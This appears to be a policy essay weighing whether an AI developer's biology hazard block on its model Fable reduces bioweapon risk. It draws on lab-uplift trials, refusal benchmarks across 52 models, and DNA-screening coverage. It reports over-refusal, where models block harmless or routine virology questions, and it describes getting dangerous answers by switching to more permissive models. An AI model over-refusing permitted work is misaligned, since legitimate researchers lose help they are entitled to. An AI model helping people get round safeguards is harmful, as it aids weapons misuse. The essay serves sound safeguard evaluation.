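A company could lose money for years by keeping a hazard rule and still protect nobody. Anthropic justifies its biology block on the grounds that it might prevent a catastrophe, but that justification fails if an attacker could get little help from Fable or could get the same help from another model.

A rule's benefit is roughly the product of three quantities: how much the unrestricted model would raise an attacker's chances, how often the rule stops the attacker, and how often the attacker then fails to find a substitute. The rule therefore achieves very little if any one of them is close to zero.

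The four views differ over who should establish these quantities. People who cite Asilomar would let the experts estimate first, as long as they publish estimates that others can correct. Asilomar's critics don't want the same people to judge both the danger and the remedy. Those who prefer the DNA suppliers' example would ask for a public standard and test orders. Someone objecting on behalf of Jakarta would say that a laboratory that goes without an answer is owed some evidence that withholding it makes anyone safer.

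### What outsiders could inspect

The biologists of 1975 published their guesses along with their reasons, so other scientists could test them. In the late 1970s Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, and results like this helped NIH relax its rules.

Fewer people could check the advice on H5N1 when it mattered, before the journals published the papers. Until then, most health officials in the affected countries had to rely on the NSABB and the participants in Geneva to tell them what the papers contained.

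The IGSC publishes its protocol, and although its members keep their screening systems private, an outsider can test them by placing an order. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered pieces of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the order. Anybody can understand this result without knowing how a supplier's software works, but it doesn't mean that suppliers miss 95% of all dangerous orders, because the team had made its orders hard to spot.

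Outsiders can fairly easily test how often an AI classifier blocks harmless questions, by sending some and counting the refusals. Testing how often it misses dangerous requests is much harder. Anthropic has described the classifier's constitution without publishing it in full, and when it announced 85% fewer biology fallbacks, it gave no figure for the dangerous requests that the old and new versions missed. To measure this independently, a researcher would need truly dangerous questions, experts to judge the answers, and the company's permission, since otherwise she would look like an attacker.

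In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declined to recommend an ideal combination of safeguards because researchers were still working out how to measure their resistance to attack. A year later, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found that there was still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between companies.

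Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a list of what a classifier misses would help attackers. DNA screening has the same difficulty. The Institute for Progress describes a screening system called SecureDNA, whose developers were considering adding newly recognised hazards without telling customers or suppliers why an order had matched one. Some suppliers thought this would make it harder to deal with customers whose orders were flagged. But Anthropic could publish a classifier's overall error rate, which gives away much less than a list of its errors.

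### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best public evidence on how much a model helps an untrained person comes from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They were taught only safety and, before the random assignment, how to use AI models.

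The three tasks in the core sequence were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The virus was adeno-associated, the kind the researcher in Lyon works with, so the participants practised skills that somebody could misuse but made nothing dangerous. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

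Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

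These results are less reassuring than the headline figures suggest. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked biologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records to predict the result. Hong and colleagues report forecasts that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. Both percentages were far too high, but so few people finished that the trial cannot rule out the predicted ratio. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. In its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

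### What Anthropic says about Fable

In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", by which it meant capabilities that the actor could not find anywhere else. The system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks that Anthropic published with the June release, is more precise about who would benefit. It covers Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable, and uses two thresholds:

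- The first concerns people with basic technical training who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether the model would significantly help them, and treated the threshold as crossed.
- The second concerns new weapons, and whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of this, though less clearly than earlier models had. It still thought that the model could probably speed up expert teams and materially increase their chances of success.

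The strongest piece of evidence on the second threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

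Every team used the model, so the exercise can't show how well the specialists would have done without it. The time savings are the graders' estimates, not measurements. Luck also matters with only six teams. If all six were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five. The result fits Anthropic's reading that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but it also fits several others.

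Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, though outside experts took part in some. Reviewers at MCNAIR examined the company's later judgement on Mythos 5.1 and encouraged it to run larger studies with human participants and to work with third parties on new evaluations and independent risk assessments.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Hong and colleagues found little benefit, and Anthropic expects a significant one, but they were asking about different models, people and kinds of work.

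Most of the trial took place before the release of GPT-5, and Fable came out almost a year after the trial began. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models of 2025 had often given them wrong advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use. These mistakes were part of what protected the public in 2025, and models from 2026 made fewer of them.

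The participants in the trial were also beginners, who often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Experts can, and they have the equipment and practical skill to act on it. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London said that when existing programmes use AI, it amplifies existing expertise and does not remove the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report of a Guardian article. Anthropic's concern about new weapons is mainly about such experts.

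Finally, the trial measured hands-on lab work, while Anthropic's exercises mostly measured planning and design. AI helps beginners a great deal with work at a computer. Scale Labs and its partners found that non-experts with AI consistently outperformed people limited to internet search, and outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks.

Experts disagree about how much reassurance to take from the gap between computer work and laboratory work. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence, since the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. According to Enikos' Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis, Drew Endy considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, but expects a larger effect from models trained directly on biological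 data.

The two findings are compatible, but Anthropic could still be wrong. No published laboratory trial has yet tested Fable or a comparable model as Hong and colleagues tested its predecessors. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off, and Anthropic's experts generally used a version without safeguards. Both sets of results are therefore evidence of how much an unrestricted model would help, but neither measures how often the hazard rule stops anyone.

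By Anthropic's own assessment in the system card, a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of using the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. Anthropic does not think states are currently making this a priority. But when the company defended the biology block in August, it cited the weapons programmes that several states probably run. The block is likely to be most effective against capable groups that lack a state's resources, and Anthropic has published little about how many such groups exist.

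### What 52 models refused

How often models refuse dangerous questions is easier to measure. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, put 542 questions to 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. Most of them work at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Massachusetts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions, which fall into three sets:

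- 249 concern the narrow range of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Marshall and colleagues think that models should refuse these for practically everyone.
- 149 concern dual-use research. Models should refuse these for the general public but answer them for verified scientists.
- 144 are harmless, although many of them touch on sensitive subjects. Models should always answer these.

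The researchers asked each model every question ten times. Three smaller AI models voted on whether each reply contained the requested information, unless a developer's filter had already blocked the request. Partial answers and answers with warnings counted as answers.

Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% on the first two sets combined. The table shows some of the results, including those for four models that Marshall and colleagues retested on 2 July with the same questions.

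| Model | Developer | Open-weight? | Refused in first test | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | No | 96.4% | Not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | No | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | No | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | No | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-oss 120B | OpenAI | Yes | 47.1% | Not retested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | No | 45.5% | 73.5% |
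| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | Yes | 33.4% | Not retested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | Yes | 5.6% | Not retested |

Three of the four retested models changed by 12 points or more within weeks, though their names stayed the same. Outside checks therefore soon go out of date. If a government had approved one of those three models in May, the model in use by July would have been different. The change in Gemini is encouraging in one respect, because Google added a filter that raised refusals of dangerous questions by 28 points and hardly affected refusals of harmless ones.

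The strictest models also refused more harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7% of them, while most of the 52 models refused less than 2%. On Youden's J, the measure Weidener and colleagues used, Sonnet scored 0.73 and the less strict Grok 4.20 scored between 0.75 and 0.78 in its first test. But J gives equal weight to answering a dangerous question and refusing a harmless one, so someone who thinks a dangerous answer does far more harm should still prefer Sonnet.

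A high refusal rate also partly reflects agreement with SecureBio about where to draw the line. More than a third of the questions that models were supposed to refuse concern dual-use research, including methods for measuring how much of a pathogen a sample contains. A virologist might ask about these methods as part of her routine work, and the benchmark would count a refusal as a success. The mistaken refusals by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 clustered among harmless questions close to that line, so most of the disagreement is about work like hers and very little is about school biology.

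The study also shows that outsiders can find weaknesses that developers may miss. One topic, which Marshall and colleagues left unnamed for safety, accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous questions that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it. Developers who test only their own models, with their own questions, can easily share a blind spot like this without knowing it.

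### The arithmetic of partial coverage

Partial coverage limits what even a very strict company can achieve. Suppose suppliers with 80% of the DNA market screen orders and catch 90% of the bad ones. If bad orders arrive at random, screening stops 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of them.

People with bad intentions may deliberately order from suppliers that don't screen. If half of them do so and the rest choose at random, screening stops only 36% of them (half of 72%). If all of them do, it stops none. Repeated attempts also make screening less effective. Someone who chooses suppliers at random and tries three times has only about a 37% chance (0.72³) of being stopped every time, unless the suppliers warn one another.

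Getting the remaining suppliers to screen would help more than stricter screening by the companies that already do it. If those companies raised their catch rate from 90% to 99%, the overall rate would rise only from 72% to 79%, and buyers could still use suppliers that don't screen. Having the remaining suppliers screen at the original 90% would close that gap and raise the overall rate to 90%.

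Switching AI models is easier than switching DNA suppliers, and AI developers don't alert one another to refused requests as IGSC members do. Marshall and colleagues counted how many of their 398 dangerous or dual-use questions a person could get answered by trying different models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379, and six models together answered 388. By this measure, Anthropic's strictness makes almost no difference to whether a person can get an answer.

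The count overstates the problem, however, because Marshall and colleagues recorded whether a model answered but not whether its answer was any good. A model can answer readily and be wrong, as the 2025 models often were when they advised the novices. The size of the problem therefore depends on how good the permissive models are.

### Open-weight models and time

The most permissive models in the study were mostly open-weight, and the rest were older and smaller closed models. No open-weight model refused even half of the questions. Once an open-weight model is released, outsiders can examine it as closely as they like, but its developer can't add a filter, watch for misuse or withdraw it, so nobody can enforce a hazard rule on it.

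SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, and concludes that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June. If the four-month gap applied to biology, an open-weight model of similar ability would have appeared around the beginning of October, and the claim that attackers could not find Fable's capabilities elsewhere would no longer have been true.

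The gap in biology may well be longer. The four-month estimate comes from a measure of general ability, and a model can catch up in programming or mathematics while remaining worse at virology. Some developers also remove dangerous biology from the training data.

SecureBio's conclusion is a little too pessimistic even if the gap is four months, because closed models improve too. At any moment, the block withholds roughly the last four months of progress from people who would misuse it. That delay has some value if others use the time, for instance to improve vaccines or DNA screening, and a one-year gap would be worth about three times as much. But delaying misuse is less valuable than preventing it, and the virologist in Jakarta also stays four months behind for as long as the rule lasts.

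DNA screening matters more as open-weight models improve, because a model running on someone's own computer can explain a method but cannot supply the material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) lists DNA synthesis screening among the checks that make misuse less likely to succeed after a model has helped. In June, heads of AI companies asked Congress to make screening compulsory, which would provide a safeguard that still works when the companies' own safeguards have failed.

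### Audits and trials

An outside audit could measure how often the rule stops dangerous requests. GovAI recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, along with the share of harmless requests blocked. It also recommends reporting these separately for each way of offering a model, because vetted users and the public get different safeguards. The auditor should keep the test questions from developers, so that they can't train their classifiers to pass, and should repeat the test whenever a classifier changes.

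An auditor needs a large sample to show that a classifier rarely misses dangerous requests. If the auditor sends 300 independent dangerous requests and the classifier catches them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the auditor would need about 3,000 requests without a miss.

Several bodies could do this work. SecureBio already tests some models before release, asks for versions without safety filters, and has published findings independently of the developers. According to its announcement, it also belongs to a consortium that will build evaluations of biological and other weapons risks for the European Commission over three years. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan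 Times. Because the two companies may provide most of the lab's budget, it will need safeguards to protect its independence if it audits them. BioTIER also had some funding from AI firms, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the questions or the analysis.

Access still depends on the companies' goodwill. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected companies and agencies worked only because one company chose to act responsibly. None of these bodies answers to Indonesia, either. An auditor could partly remedy that by letting health ministries elsewhere contribute harmless questions from their own laboratories and publishing those results separately.

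New laboratory trials could establish how much the models help. They would need current models, both beginners and people with some training, and larger groups. With a success rate of 6.6% in the control group, a trial would need roughly 300 participants in each group, about four times as many as in 2025, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Researchers could add a third group that uses the model with its safeguards switched on to measure the effect of the hazard rule itself, which nobody has yet done in a laboratory.

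Such trials are slow. In reflections on the 2025 trial published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one researcher warns that studies this thorough often do not fit into commercial release cycles. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues dated their paper 18 February 2026. Those six months are longer than the estimated lead of closed models over open ones, so a company that waited for the results before blocking anything would decide too late. This is a fair argument for starting with a broad block, as Anthropic did in June.

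It is a weaker argument for keeping the block without ever running the trial. A fourth group in the trial could use the best open-weight model available. If skilled participants did about as well with that model as with an unrestricted Fable, the block on virology would be keeping almost nothing from attackers, and Anthropic would struggle to justify it to the laboratory in Jakarta. If they did much better with Fable, the laboratory would at least know that the block was denying attackers substantial help.
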